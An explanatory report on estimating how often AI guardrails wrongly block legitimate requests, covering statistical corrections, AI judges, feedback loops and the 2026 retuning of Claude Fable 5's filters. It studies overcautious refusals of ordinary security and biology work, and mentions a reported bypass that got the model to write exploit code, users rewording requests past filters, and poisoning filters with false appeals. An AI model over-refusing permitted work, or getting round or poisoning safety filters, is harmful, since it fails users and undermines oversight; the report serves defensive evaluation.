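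| Prediction-powered inference | ±7.8 points | ±12.0 points |
| PPI++ | ±6.8 points | ±8.8 points |

With the better judge, PPI++ makes 100 human verdicts about as precise as 173 would be on their own. At five minutes per review, that saves about six hours, which is useful but modest for 15,000 AI labels. Having the judge label a million more blocks would barely change the margin of error, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 blocks that people read.

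All these methods depend on the reviewers being right. If they aren't, the judge's "error rates" measure only its agreement with them, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out. Error-prone reviewers like those described earlier, who would judge only 58% of blocks to be wrong, would pull every corrected estimate towards 58%.

### Ruling out implausible judges

With very few human labels, the estimated error rates can be far off by chance. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to prevent this with constrained maximum likelihood. They choose the values of $\theta$, $s$ and $u$ that make all the observed labels most probable, considering only values within a plausible range for the judge.

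The 100 reviewed blocks in the example fall into four groups. The judge recognises 56 of the 70 wrong blocks and misses 14, and it mislabels 3 of the 30 correct blocks and gets 27 right. If the judge labels $n_1$ of the unreviewed blocks wrong and $n_0$ correct, the log-likelihood is

$$\begin{aligned}\ell ={}& 56\log[\theta s] + 14\log[\theta(1-s)] + 3\log[(1-\theta)u] + 27\log[(1-\theta)(1-u)] \\ &+ n_1\log r + n_0\log(1-r), \qquad r = \theta s + (1-\theta)u\end{aligned}$$

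Maximising this without constraints gives an estimate about as precise as that of PPI++ in large samples. Shen and colleagues limit $s$ and $u$ to 75% credible intervals calculated from the human-labelled cases. Here those intervals would be roughly 74% to 85% for $s$ and 6% to 19% for $u$, and more human labels would narrow them.

They tested the method on two public datasets. On Jigsaw, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, they estimated how often a small language model misclassified comments, with a larger model as the judge. On SafeRLHF, they estimated how often the model Alpaca-7B gave unsafe answers. The constraints cut the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. A version that also divided the cases by the judge's confidence cut the error by up to about 23% on Jigsaw and more than 30% on SafeRLHF, with the largest gains when human labels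 were scarce.

The typical error shrinks by a smaller percentage than the mean squared error. A 9% reduction in mean squared error makes the typical error about 5% smaller, and a 30% reduction makes it about 16% smaller. In the example, the margin of 6.8 points would shrink to 6.5 or 5.7.

The drawback is some bias when the true error rates lie outside the limits, which will happen fairly often with 75% intervals. Shen and colleagues show that if the limits are fixed and wrong, the bias remains however much data arrives. When 70% of blocks are wrong, an error in the assumed $s$ shifts the estimate about 2.3 times as much as an equal error in $u$. Their theory covers only fixed values of $s$ and $u$, not intervals estimated from the same labels, so only the experiments support the method as they use it.

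### Reusing old error rates

A deployer would like to measure the judge once and then stop paying reviewers. *Semi-Automated Estimation of Weighted Rates for E-commerce Catalog Quality Monitoring*, by Sadinle, Bouyarmane and colleagues, describes a similar scheme that Amazon has for finding errors in product listings. Human auditors measure a classifier's error rates at the start of each cycle, and the same correction then turns its raw counts into estimates for the rest of the cycle.

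The scheme allows the share of defective listings to change, as long as the signs shown by each type of listing, defective or sound, stay the same. For a guardrail, this means the judge must keep recognising 80% of wrong blocks and mislabelling 10% of correct ones.

Rogan–Gladen is better suited to this than prediction-powered inference, as Lee and colleagues stress. Suppose the false share drops to 40% and the judge's error rates stay the same. The judge now labels 38% of blocks as wrong. With the old error rates, Rogan–Gladen gives the correct share, (0.38 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 40%. Prediction-powered inference adds last month's adjustment of 11 percentage points and gives 49%.

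But the judge's error rates often change, because they are averages over easy and hard cases. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three judges that graded AI agents working on websites. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes in the shortest third of sessions, but only 18% to 48% in the longest sessions.

A deployer could easily run into the same problem. Suppose reviewers measure the judge's accuracy on blocks from short chats, and the deployer then applies the correction to blocks from long agent sessions. In those sessions, the judge correctly labels only 45% of wrong blocks. If 70% of the blocks are wrong, the judge labels 34.5% of all the blocks as wrong, and the correction changes that to 35%. This estimate is half the true value, and a larger sample would make the deployer more confident in it without making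 it more accurate.

Comparisons between two filters are even less reliable. Suppose 70% of the old filter's blocks are wrong, and 60% of the new filter's. The new filter's mistakes are more obvious, so the judge recognises 95% of them, compared with 80% of the old filter's. It labels 59% of the old filter's blocks wrong and 61% of the new filter's. Applying the same correction to both gives estimates of 70% and 73%, which wrongly rank the new filter as worse.

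Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. Two language models answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject exam, and AI judges graded them. In biology, one judge's Youden's $J$ was 0.38 on one model's answers but only 0.09 on the other's. Sharing one set of error rates between the models produced a confident conclusion in the wrong direction. Fiedler recommends measuring $J$ separately for each system before sharing a correction, which requires some of the labelling that sharing was meant to avoid.

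Ameur and colleagues recommend a random human audit as the default whenever there is a budget for one. Each case has a known chance of human review. The reviewed cases then correct the judge-based prediction, each weighted by the inverse of its chance of review, as in random release. In their partly simulated benchmark of four agents, a single correction for all agents was off by as much as 24.5 percentage points and did not rank the four correctly in any of 250 runs. With random audits, the largest bias was below 0.3 points.

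They also tested what happens when a team checks the interval after every new case, as it might with a live dashboard. In 200 simulated streams of 3,000 cases each, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value at every look in only 53.5% of streams. A confidence sequence, a type of interval built for repeated looks, did so in 99.5% but was wider. The deployer can avoid the problem more simply by choosing the sample size in advance and calculating the interval once.

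### Inferring error rates from agreement

Some methods are meant to work without human labels. If several judges label the same blocks, their pattern of agreement contains information about how accurate they are. Dawid and Skene showed in 1979 how to estimate raters' error rates without an answer key. In their latent-class model, every block belongs to one of two hidden classes, wrong or correct, and each judge has its own error rate for each class. The model also assumes that judges err independently within a class, so if one judge mislabels a wrong block, the others are no more likely than usual to mislabel it.

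Two judges aren't enough. Their labels form four possible patterns, whose shares add up to 100%, so the data give three independent numbers for five unknowns, which are the false share and two error rates for each judge. Three judges give eight patterns, and so seven numbers for seven unknowns. Hui and Walter found another way in 1980, by applying two tests to two populations. If the false share differs between two products but the judges' error rates don't, two judges give six numbers for six unknowns.

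The algebra for three judges is short. Let $c_{12}$ be the covariance between the labels of judges 1 and 2, which measures how much more often they agree than chance would predict, and let $T$ be the average product of all three judges' deviations from their means. If the judges err independently, then

$$c_{12} = \theta(1-\theta)J_1J_2, \qquad T = \theta(1-\theta)(1-2\theta)J_1J_2J_3$$

where $J_1$, $J_2$ and $J_3$ are now the three judges' Youden's $J$. Dividing $T^2$ by the product of the three covariances cancels the judges' accuracy:

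$$\frac{T^2}{c_{12}\,c_{13}\,c_{23}} = \frac{(1-2\theta)^2}{\theta(1-\theta)}$$

For three judges like the one in the example, this comes to 0.76, so the false share is either 70% or 30%. Because $T$ is negative, the deployer can rule out 30% as long as all three judges are better than chance, which gives the correct answer of 70% without any human labels.

The estimate depends on the assumption that the judges make errors independently. Suppose that 100 of the 350 wrong blocks are questions with alarming vocabulary, which all three judges treat exactly as they treat harmful requests. Each judge independently recognises 90% of the other 250 wrong blocks, and labels 10% of the harmful requests and alarming questions as wrong blocks. The labels then look exactly as they would if 250 blocks were wrong and 250 were correct. The model fits perfectly, but it estimates the false share at 50% when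 it is really 70%, and estimates that each judge recognises 90% of wrong blocks when each really recognises 67%. Adding a fourth judge that makes the same mistake on alarming questions would make these estimates look better supported.

This is a particular danger with guardrails, because a judge is likely to share the guardrail's blind spots too. If the word "exploit" caused the filter to block a harmless request, it may also lead the judge to approve the block. Using the guardrail itself as one of the three judges doesn't help. It gave every block in the sample the same verdict, so its covariance with the other judges is zero.

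Language models share training data, benchmarks and alignment methods, so their errors may not be independent and could be related in any way. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves that the judges' labels are then compatible with any false share from 0% to 100%, because the judges might be agreeing about something unrelated to the truth. Assuming that wrong blocks tend to receive more "wrong" votes than correct ones doesn't narrow this range.

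Their own data show how badly the independence assumption can fail. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 labelled 1,000 texts for toxicity, and experts supplied the true labels. Given the models' individual error rates, if their errors were independent, all three would miss about 4.5% of the toxic texts and flag about 0.3% of the harmless ones. In fact, all three missed 14.2% and flagged 4.3%, so unanimous false alarms were about 16 times as common as independence would predict. These are the most worrying errors for anyone counting wrong blocks, because unanimous verdicts look the most certain.

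Milder dependence between judges causes smaller errors. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, the average error of the label-free estimate rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points as the judges became more dependent. A human audit of a random 10% of cases kept the error below one point at every level of dependence.

Asking one model the same question many times does not replace using different judges, because the model may repeat the same mistake. A majority vote can even make the results worse. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) includes a small model that accepted 79% of the items it should have rejected and 88% of those it should have accepted. A majority vote over many independent answers from that model would accept nearly everything.

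A deployer that distrusts independence can still get a range from one judge, provided it has outside evidence about that judge's accuracy. If the judge recognises at least a share $a$ of wrong blocks and correctly labels at least a share $b$ of correct ones, Chen and colleagues show that

$$\frac{r+b-1}{b} \;\le\; \theta \;\le\; \frac{r}{a}$$

Suppose earlier human reviews support $a$ = 75% and $b$ = 85%. If 59% of blocks are labelled as wrong, the false share lies between 52% and 79%. In the toxicity data, where 65% of texts were toxic, the same reasoning gave a range of 50% to 71%, which widened to 47% to 74% after allowing for uncertainty in the judges' measured accuracy. These ranges are wide, but they don't depend on how the judges' errors are related.

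### When the reviewers may not look

Every correction so far, apart from the latent-class models, needs some human verdicts on real blocks, and privacy commitments can make those impossible to get. Faulkner and colleagues at Microsoft note that major AI platforms offer settings with no data retention, no operator access or only restricted human review. With no retention, even an AI judge has to assess each request as it arrives, and the deployer can keep the verdict but can't check it later because the text is gone.

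Asking senders for permission helps only a little because, as with appeals, the unreviewed blocks could be right or wrong. If 100 of the 500 senders agree and reviewers find that 80 of their blocks were wrong, the overall share of wrong blocks could still be anywhere from 16% to 96%.

CorrectGuard (Faulkner et al., October 2026) aims to judge a guardrail's decisions without labelled production traffic. It trains a separate "correctness model" on public data. This model takes a text and the guardrail's decision on it, and predicts whether the decision was right. Nobody needs to see the text or have access to the guardrail's internals.

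The researchers collected 13 public datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to break its rules), other attacks and ordinary questions. They ran three open guardrails on them: IBM's Granite Guardian, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard. To imitate the move from test data to live traffic, they built the correctness model from 12 datasets and tested it on the remaining one, holding out each dataset in turn.

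The best versions used GPT-5.4 with instructions and ten labelled examples. The natural baseline is to trust every guardrail decision, and the table compares the accuracy of the two approaches:

| Guardrail | Trusting every decision | Best correctness model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Granite Guardian | 58% | 84% | 10% | 59% |
| Qwen3Guard | 68% | 79% | 7% | 46% |
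| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 69% | 83% | 6% | 49% |

The last two columns show that these guardrails missed about half of the harmful items and flagged at most a tenth of the harmless ones, so most of their errors were missed attacks. The gains, including the large one of about 25 percentage points for Granite Guardian, are therefore little evidence of how well wrong blocks can be found.

The OpenOrca dataset contains only harmless texts, so every guardrail error on it is a false positive. With Granite Guardian, two of the three GPT-5.4 versions improved accuracy on 11 of the 13 datasets, but not on OpenOrca.

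The gains also tended to be smaller for more accurate guardrails, and a live guardrail is right far more often than these were. The one in the running example makes 400 errors in a million decisions, so assuming it is always right would be 99.96% accurate. A correctness model that was 84% accurate on the same traffic would make 160,000 errors. It would make sense to apply such a model only to the 500 blocks, where the guardrail's mistakes are common.

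Even then, averaging its output wouldn't reliably estimate the false share. Several versions of the correctness model give a probability that each decision is right, but Faulkner and colleagues found that these probabilities were poorly calibrated on unseen datasets. In the best case, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy averaged about 21 percentage points. An error of that size could turn a true false share of 70% into an estimate of 49% or 91%. The Rogan–Gladen correction can't fix this without labels from the live traffic, and using error rates from the public datasets would bring back the problem of reusing old error rates.

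Faulkner and colleagues conclude that CorrectGuard ranks a guardrail's decisions well but is less useful for estimating the guardrail's overall accuracy. When one correctness model scored GPT-OSS-Safeguard's decisions, the highest-scoring fifth were right about 37 percentage points more often than the lowest-scoring fifth. The researchers recommend accepting the high-scoring decisions and sending the doubtful ones to a stronger automated reviewer.

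The task is much harder when even a model is not allowed to read the text, or any representation from which someone could reconstruct it. For this case, the researchers removed personal information, converted each text into a string of 3,072 ones and zeros, and added random noise. A small classifier using these strings improved accuracy by three percentage points for GPT-OSS-Safeguard and one for Granite Guardian, but was slightly less accurate than trusting Qwen3Guard. The strings probably retain the general subject of a request but lose the details that distinguish a harmless question from an attack.

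### Groups of conversations instead of single ones

In December 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system that makes a different compromise. A language model summarises what the user wanted in each conversation, and software groups similar summaries together. The model then writes a description of each group. Clio discards groups that are too small and removes private details, so analysts see descriptions and totals but no conversations.

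To look for over-flagging, Anthropic compared how often its safety classifiers flagged each group with how worrying the language model rated that group. A group with many flags and a harmless description is a likely source of false positives. In one such group, job seekers asked for help with their own résumés, which contain personal information. Another was about combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons.

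In the running example, the security engineers' group would stand out, with a block rate of 31% against an average of 0.05%. The other 50 wrong blocks are scattered over nearly a million requests, so comparing block rates between groups would probably miss them.

A group of people writing malware should also have a high block rate. Clio relies on a language model to tell the two cases apart, so it has the weaknesses of an AI judge. If the model, like the classifier, tends to treat security work as harmful, the blocks on the engineers' group will look correct. A mixed group is also hard to interpret, because a few harmful requests can account for all the blocks even when the group's description is harmless. Clio can show the deployer where to look for wrong blocks, but not how many there are.

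### Probing from outside

Researchers can also study a filter without using anybody's private requests, by writing their own prompts, sending them to the live system and recording which ones it refuses. Dai, Lurie, Metaxa and Friedler do this repeatedly in *Longitudinal monitoring of LLM content moderation of social issues* (2025) to follow changes over time.

Researchers who probe a system with their own prompts don't need labeled traffic, because they already know which prompts are harmless. Suppose they send the same 1,000 harmless prompts every month, and the system blocks 20 in March and 45 in April. Something in the system has changed, even if the company hasn't announced it, whereas a higher block rate on live traffic might only reflect a different mix of users. From outside, though, researchers may be unable to tell whether the filter or the model refused, or whether the company tightened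 its policy on purpose.

Faulkner and colleagues point out that the 4.5% in April, like any test-set result, applies only to the prompts the researchers chose. Researchers tend to choose borderline prompts because they would learn almost nothing from typical ones. At the running example's rate of 0.035%, a sample of 1,000 typical harmless requests would include a wrongly blocked one only about a third of the time. Measuring that rate to within 0.01 percentage points would take about 134,000 typical requests, and researchers who can't read the traffic don't know what a typical request looks like.

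The deployer can send probes too, and if it has totals like Clio's, it knows how much traffic each kind of request accounts for. Suppose its staff write 200 harmless security questions and the filter blocks 60 of them, or 30%. Applying that rate to the 1,000 requests that engineers send each day gives an estimate of about 300 wrong blocks a day, which happens to be the true number. The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the staff's questions resemble the engineers' real ones, and nobody is allowed to check that.

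## What happens when the filter is tuned on these signals

Deployers usually use these signals to change the filter as well as measure it, by retraining it, moving the threshold or adding exceptions. The new filter blocks different requests and users react to it, so the tuning affects the traffic that later signals come from. A drop in recorded mistakes may then mean that the filter has improved, or only that fewer of its mistakes are being recorded.

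### Mistakes without counterexamples

Suppose 40 of the 350 daily wrong blocks in the running example are questions about firewall logs. The deployer retrains the filter every month and labels each blocked request harmful unless somebody has objected. After a month, the training data contain about 1,200 firewall questions labelled harmful and almost none labelled harmless, because hardly any get through. The retrained filter blocks these questions more reliably, which adds another 1,200 wrong labels the next month. Wrongly allowing a harmful request is easier to correct, because it may lead to an abuse report.

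*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2017) analyses a related loop mathematically. In its model, an officer visits one of two districts each day, chosen at random in proportion to the incidents on record. Any crime the officer discovers is added to the record, which makes another visit to that district more likely. Suppose a visit to district A turns up a crime 10% of the time and a visit to district B 11% of the time. B has 52% of the crime, but in the long run the officer visits B every day.

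Even if both districts have the same crime rate, the long-run split is a random draw that depends only on how many incidents each district had at the start. With 609 and 379 incidents, the paper's historical counts for two Oakland districts, the split would settle near 62 to 38, and more patrols would never correct it.

These results assume that the record contains only crimes the officer discovers. Adding reports from residents weakens the loop considerably. If reports and discoveries have equal weight, the paper's formula implies that the officer goes to district B about 54% of the time, close to the correct 52%. With the estimated drug-use rates for the two Oakland districts, the officer goes to the busier one about 60% of the time instead of 56.7%. As Ensign and colleagues say, reports don't remove the distortion, but in these cases they reduce it to a few percentage points.

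That relies on residents reporting crime at its true rate everywhere. Appeals are a guardrail's closest equivalent to residents' reports, and they fall far short of this standard. The comparison with policing is also loose, because police find crime where they go, while a deployer learns least about the requests it blocks. The comparison better fits a safety team that looks for misuse mainly in topics where it found misuse before.

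To fix this, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding more of the incidents discovered in districts that police visit more often. If police spend 90% of their days in one of two districts, the model should discard 90% of the incidents they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. This is a variant of the Horvitz–Thompson weighting used for random release, and it has the same limit. If nobody visits a district, there are no discovered incidents to reweight. Likewise, the firewall questions can't be reweighted until the deployer reviews or releases some of them.

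### Overrides that become rules

The deployer of a coding agent may let it run a command without asking from then on once a user has overridden three blocks of that command. Suppose each of the 500 daily blocks is for a command that comes up every day and, as in the earlier example, people override 97% of wrong blocks and 86% of correct ones. If each decision is independent, after three days the agent can run 91% of the harmless commands and 64% of the dangerous ones without asking.

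| | At the start | After three days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocks per day | 500 | 86 |
| Wrong blocks | 350 | 31 |
| Dangerous commands caught | 150 of 200 | 55 of 200 |

Wrong blocks fall by 91%, and the share of blocks that are wrong drops from 70% to 36%, so the change looks like a success to anyone who watches only false positives. But the filter's detection rate also drops, from 75% to about 27%. The 95 newly exempt dangerous commands no longer trigger prompts, so the log won't contain any further decisions about them.

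Assuming independence probably understates the share of dangerous commands that get an exception. Someone who approves by reflex will approve all three times, which pushes the share towards 86%. Exceptions that expire after a month would make people decide again, but would also lead to more prompts.

### Relief for people who appeal

Misuse filters don't usually allow overrides, so their deployers have to learn from appeals. Suppose the 350 wrong blocks a day fall on two new groups of users. Group A uses the deployer's own app, which puts an appeal button on every block notice. Group B uses other companies' apps, most of which have no such button. Group A gets 200 of the wrong blocks and files 26 justified appeals a day, while group B gets 150 wrong blocks and files two justified appeals.

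The deployer retrains the filter on these appeals. This removes 90% of group A's wrong blocks and none of group B's:

| | Wrong blocks before | Appeals before | Wrong blocks after | Appeals after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | 200 | 26 | 20 | 2.6 |
| Group B | 150 | 2 | 150 | 2 |
| Total | 350 | 28 | 170 | 4.6 |

Appeals fall by 84%, but wrong blocks fall by only 51%. A deployer that measured progress by appeals would expect about 57 wrong blocks to remain, but there are 170. Group B now has 88% of the wrong blocks, up from 43%, but still files fewer than half of the appeals. The next round of tuning will therefore favour group A again.

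The block count is an easy way to check the improvement estimated from appeals. An 84% cut in wrong blocks would remove 294 of the 350, but the filter makes only 180 fewer blocks than before. Unless traffic has changed or the filter now catches more harm, the estimate must be too high.

The gap between the drop in appeals and the drop in wrong blocks is smaller if the two groups ask similar questions. If half of group B's wrong blocks resembled group A's and the retraining fixed 90% of those too, wrong blocks would fall by 71% and appeals by 87%.

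Users' silence can also affect the training labels. *The War Against Spam*, an early account of Gmail's spam filter by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, explains that users label only the filter's mistakes, so Google had to find its examples of correct decisions among messages that nobody had corrected. Many users rarely checked their spam folders, so some wrongly filtered messages could end up in the training data as confirmed spam. Google used heuristics to reduce this problem when it sampled messages for training.

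If the deployer in the example treated every block without an appeal as correct, it would mislabel 322 of the 350 wrong blocks. It would then train the filter on more than 11 mislabeled wrong blocks for each one labeled correctly.

### Users who adapt

The numbers can also change because users adapt to the filter. In the running example, the filter wrongly blocks 300 requests a day from security engineers. Over three months, the engineers learn which words trigger it. They reword 100 of these daily requests so that they pass and stop sending another 100, while the remaining 100 are still blocked. Total wrong blocks fall from 350 to 150 a day without any change to the filter. If the deployer retuned the filter during the same three months, it would probably credit the tuning for the drop.

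The comment to Axios by Perla, the routing company's founder, suggests that interventions push some customers away from Claude. It isn't evidence of how many people reword their questions or stop asking them.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of models that influence the data they later encounter. Let $\theta$ be the filter's settings, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ the traffic that arrives when those settings are live, and $\ell(Z;\theta)$ the cost of the filter's decision on a request $Z$. The *performative risk* is the average cost on the traffic that the filter itself brings about:

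$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

A filter is *performatively optimal* if no other settings have a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other settings would do better on the traffic it has now:

$$\theta_{S} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{S})}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

Retraining a stable filter produces the same filter. That filter may be right only for the users who remain, but the deployer may take the lack of change as a sign that it is right in general.

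Suppose a topic attracts 100 harmless and 10 harmful requests a day when the filter allows it. If the filter blocks the topic, most honest users give up, leaving 5 harmless and 10 harmful requests a day. Each wrong block counts as a loss of 1, and each missed harmful request as a loss of 5.

| Traffic | Cost of blocking it | Cost of allowing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arriving at a filter that blocks (5 harmless, 10 harmful) | 5 | 50 |
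| Arriving at a filter that allows (100 harmless, 10 harmful) | 100 | 50 |

Both filters are stable. A deployer that blocks the topic sees mostly harmful requests, while one that allows it sees mostly harmless requests, so each keeps its current policy.

Blocking is also performatively optimal, with an average loss of 0.33 per request (5 / 15) against 0.45 for allowing (50 / 110), but only because the 95 requests that people no longer send are not counted. If each of them adds a loss of 1, the total is 100 a day for blocking and 50 for allowing. A performatively optimal filter can therefore be a bad one if the loss function leaves out the people the filter drove away.

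Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a single stable point under certain conditions. The cost function must be smooth, with a constant $\beta$ that limits how fast its slope changes, and strongly convex, with a constant $\gamma$ for how sharply it curves. Traffic must also respond gently to the settings. If $W_1$ is the earth mover's distance, which measures how far one distribution is from another, then

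$$W_1\big(\mathcal{D}(\theta),\mathcal{D}(\theta')\big) \le \varepsilon\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert \quad\text{with}\quad \varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

If the loss also changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the data, every stable point is within $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$ of every optimum. So retraining gets close to the best settings when users barely react to the filter. The topic above violates these conditions because it has only two settings, and the traffic jumps when the filter switches between them.

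Retraining may also never produce a stable filter. One of the paper's counterexamples is easy to adapt to guardrails. Let $\theta$ be a filter's strictness on a topic, from 0 to 1, and let $y$ be 1 if a request is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The loss is $(y-\theta)^2$. Attackers stay away when the strictness is ½ or more, so every request is harmless, but below ½, every request is harmful. After a month at ½ or more, the deployer has seen only harmless requests and sets the strictness to 0. The attackers come back, so the deployer sets it to 1, and the cycle repeats forever. The loss is lowest at ½, but a deployer who started there would move to 0 at the next retraining.

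Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that stable models can be far from optimal, and give conditions under which a deployer can efficiently minimise performative risk directly. According to a survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), neither stability nor optimality implies the other in general. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the retraining results to neural networks by letting the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) covers how to detect when a model's own predictions have caused its data to drift.

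The original theory assumes that the same filter always produces the same traffic, but attackers keep learning, so traffic can change even when the filter doesn't. It also assumes that the deployer sees the true label of each case, but blocking a case tends to hide its label. The convergence result therefore gives reason to expect less trouble when users react weakly, but it doesn't guarantee that a retrained guardrail will stabilize.

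### False reports

Some people want to corrupt the signals. Gmail's "Not Spam" button lets users correct the filter when it wrongly blocks an email, and Taylor and colleagues describe how Google used these clicks to help rate senders' reputations. A spammer who controls many accounts can therefore send spam to them and report it as legitimate.

*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes how some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly try to mislead the filter by reporting massive amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. This figure counts attempts, so it doesn't show how often the method worked.

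Attackers may not need much of the training data. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker with access to only 1% of the training messages could make the spam filter SpamBayes useless. They also demonstrated attacks that stopped a victim from receiving particular emails. So an attacker can poison a filter to block legitimate messages, such as a competitor's, as well as to let harmful ones through.

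The guardrail in the running example receives 34 appeals a day, so an attacker with 50 accounts could outnumber the real appeals by filing one false appeal from each account. False appeals do less damage if a reviewer rules on each one before it can affect training. A thumbs-down that feeds directly into training gets no such review. Bursztein advises against any direct loop between user feedback and penalties, and assumes that attackers will abuse every feedback mechanism.

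### After a publicised miss

When a harmful request gets through and the press or a government hears of it, the deployer is under pressure to tighten the filter quickly. Wrong blocks seldom create similar pressure, because the harm is spread over many users who each lose one answer. The deployer may therefore tighten the filter after every scandal and loosen it only when staff have time. If each scandal raised the number of wrong blocks by 20% and each later loosening cut it by 10%, the number would double after nine rounds.

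With repeated tightening, each cut in one type of error also causes a larger increase in the other. In Bursztein's invented example, cutting one type from 0.3% to 0.2% raises the other from 0.3% to 0.42%, and cutting it further to 0.1% raises the other to 2%.

The pressure can also favour leniency. Google tuned Gmail to minimise the rate of good emails sent to the spam folder (0.05%) and accepted a somewhat higher rate of missed spam (0.1%). Both errors affect Gmail's users, who mind losing an important email more than deleting some spam. With a misuse filter, wrong blocks affect the users but missed harm often affects other people, so the deployer hears about each error from a different group.

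### Fable 5 from June to September 2026

Anthropic retuned the filters on Claude Fable 5 several times in three months and gave reasons each time, so the record of those changes is a useful real-world comparison for these loops.

| Date | What changed | Anthropic's stated reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 9 | Launch with a wide safety margin and almost all biology blocked | To release the model safely without waiting for more precise filters |
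| June 30 | New cyber classifier that blocks the bypass Amazon reported, but flags more routine coding | To stop the reported technique |
| August 7 | Rewritten biology rules and a retrained classifier | To reduce false positives |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1, with searches for vulnerabilities in source code allowed | To help defenders and respond to customer feedback |

The June retraining is the clearest example of a publicised miss leading to a stricter filter. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It considered the behaviour a borderline case involving only routine defensive work.

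The US government nevertheless imposed export controls after learning of the report. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone from June 12 until July 1. It trained the stricter classifier during the suspension and acknowledged that the classifier would flag more benign requests. The record therefore supports each step from the reported bypass to the increase in wrong blocks, but it doesn't include the size of that increase.

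Anthropic's procedures also treat the two errors differently. Its July framework grades each bypass on a five-level severity scale, and staff may raise the calculated level but can't lower it. Researchers can submit bypasses through a dedicated programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, and Anthropic said it was setting up a team to watch key reporting channels around the clock. The same post offers an email address for feedback on the filters in general.

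But Anthropic later loosened the filters, which doesn't fit the strongest version of the theory, that nothing ever reverses a tightening. It asked experts inside and outside the company for feedback on the rewritten biology rules before retraining the classifier, and in September it relaxed the cyber rules as well. The system card says that Fable 5.1 keeps a wider safety margin because of its greater cyber capabilities, and its filters still trigger more often than those of Opus 5. So the reversal was only partial, though the model had also become more capable of harm.

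It is harder to establish whether complaints caused the loosening. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* lists safeguards among the customer feedback that the new model addresses. But Anthropic had promised from the start to narrow the filters. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported at launch that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and expected benign fallbacks to decline. The August and September changes might have happened on the same schedule without the complaints. The faster reversal of the hidden safeguard, which Goldman reported, is better evidence that protest can change a policy.

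We also can't infer that the users who complained most got the most relief. In August, ordinary health questions became much less likely to trigger a fallback, while professional biology research still triggered one. Anthropic may have received more complaints about health questions, but those questions are also less dangerous, which is a simpler reason to relax the rules for them.

The September announcement describes the 60% reduction both as a drop in false positives and as a drop in interventions per session. It confirms that part of the drop came from the new permission to search for vulnerabilities, not from better classification.

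The system card's defensive coding test avoids one of the feedback loops. Because its sessions came from users of older models, the sample could still include people who had given up on Fable 5 or learned to reword their questions for it.

At the June launch, Anthropic required 30-day retention of all traffic on its most capable models, partly to find and reduce false positives. The retained traffic let it review blocks that nobody appealed. In September, Anthropic began letting eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention, so it can't review those customers' blocks later.

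### Breaking the loops

The most useful safeguard is an audit sample, a random sample that the deployer keeps for measurement and never uses for tuning. After the retuning in the two-group example, the filter makes 320 blocks a day, 170 of them wrong. Reviewing 100 random blocks would give an estimate of roughly 140 to 200 wrong blocks a day, enough to rule out the 57 estimated from appeals. The review would take two reviewers about 17 hours in total.

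The deployer also has to leave 100 good examples out of training, and may be tempted not to. Suppose it trained on the original sample of 100 blocks, 70 of which were wrong, and the new filter fixed only those 70. A second test on the same sample would find no wrong blocks, even though 280 remained in the day's traffic. Drawing a new sample for each test prevents this. Bursztein recommends a "golden dataset" of attacks and normal content that every new classifier must handle correctly before launch. This helps catch sudden failures, but a curated set can't be used to estimate the production error rate.

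An audit of blocked requests misses the questions that people have stopped asking. For less serious categories, the deployer could give a random 1% of accounts a milder filter for three months. If those accounts sent 10% more security questions per account than the rest, the stricter filter would probably be discouraging people from asking. Some of the accounts with the milder filter would belong to attackers, and other attackers would open new accounts until they got it.

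Random release provides labels for requests that the filter would otherwise block. If the 40 firewall questions are among the 400 blocked requests eligible for release, a 5% release rate lets through about two of them a day, or 60 a month, which is enough to show that most are harmless. The deployer has to keep releasing blocked requests at random after every retuning, because each new filter can make new mistakes. In the earlier example, this lets through about four additional harmful requests a day, and it isn't an option for the most dangerous categories.

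The estimate can be corrected by weighting each group's appeals by how many wrong blocks they represent. Group A appeals 13% of its wrong blocks, so each appeal represents about 7.7 of them. Group B appeals 1.3%, so each appeal represents about 75. After the retuning, group A files 2.6 appeals and group B files 2, so the weighted total is 2.6 × 7.7 + 2 × 75, or about 170, which matches the true number of wrong blocks.

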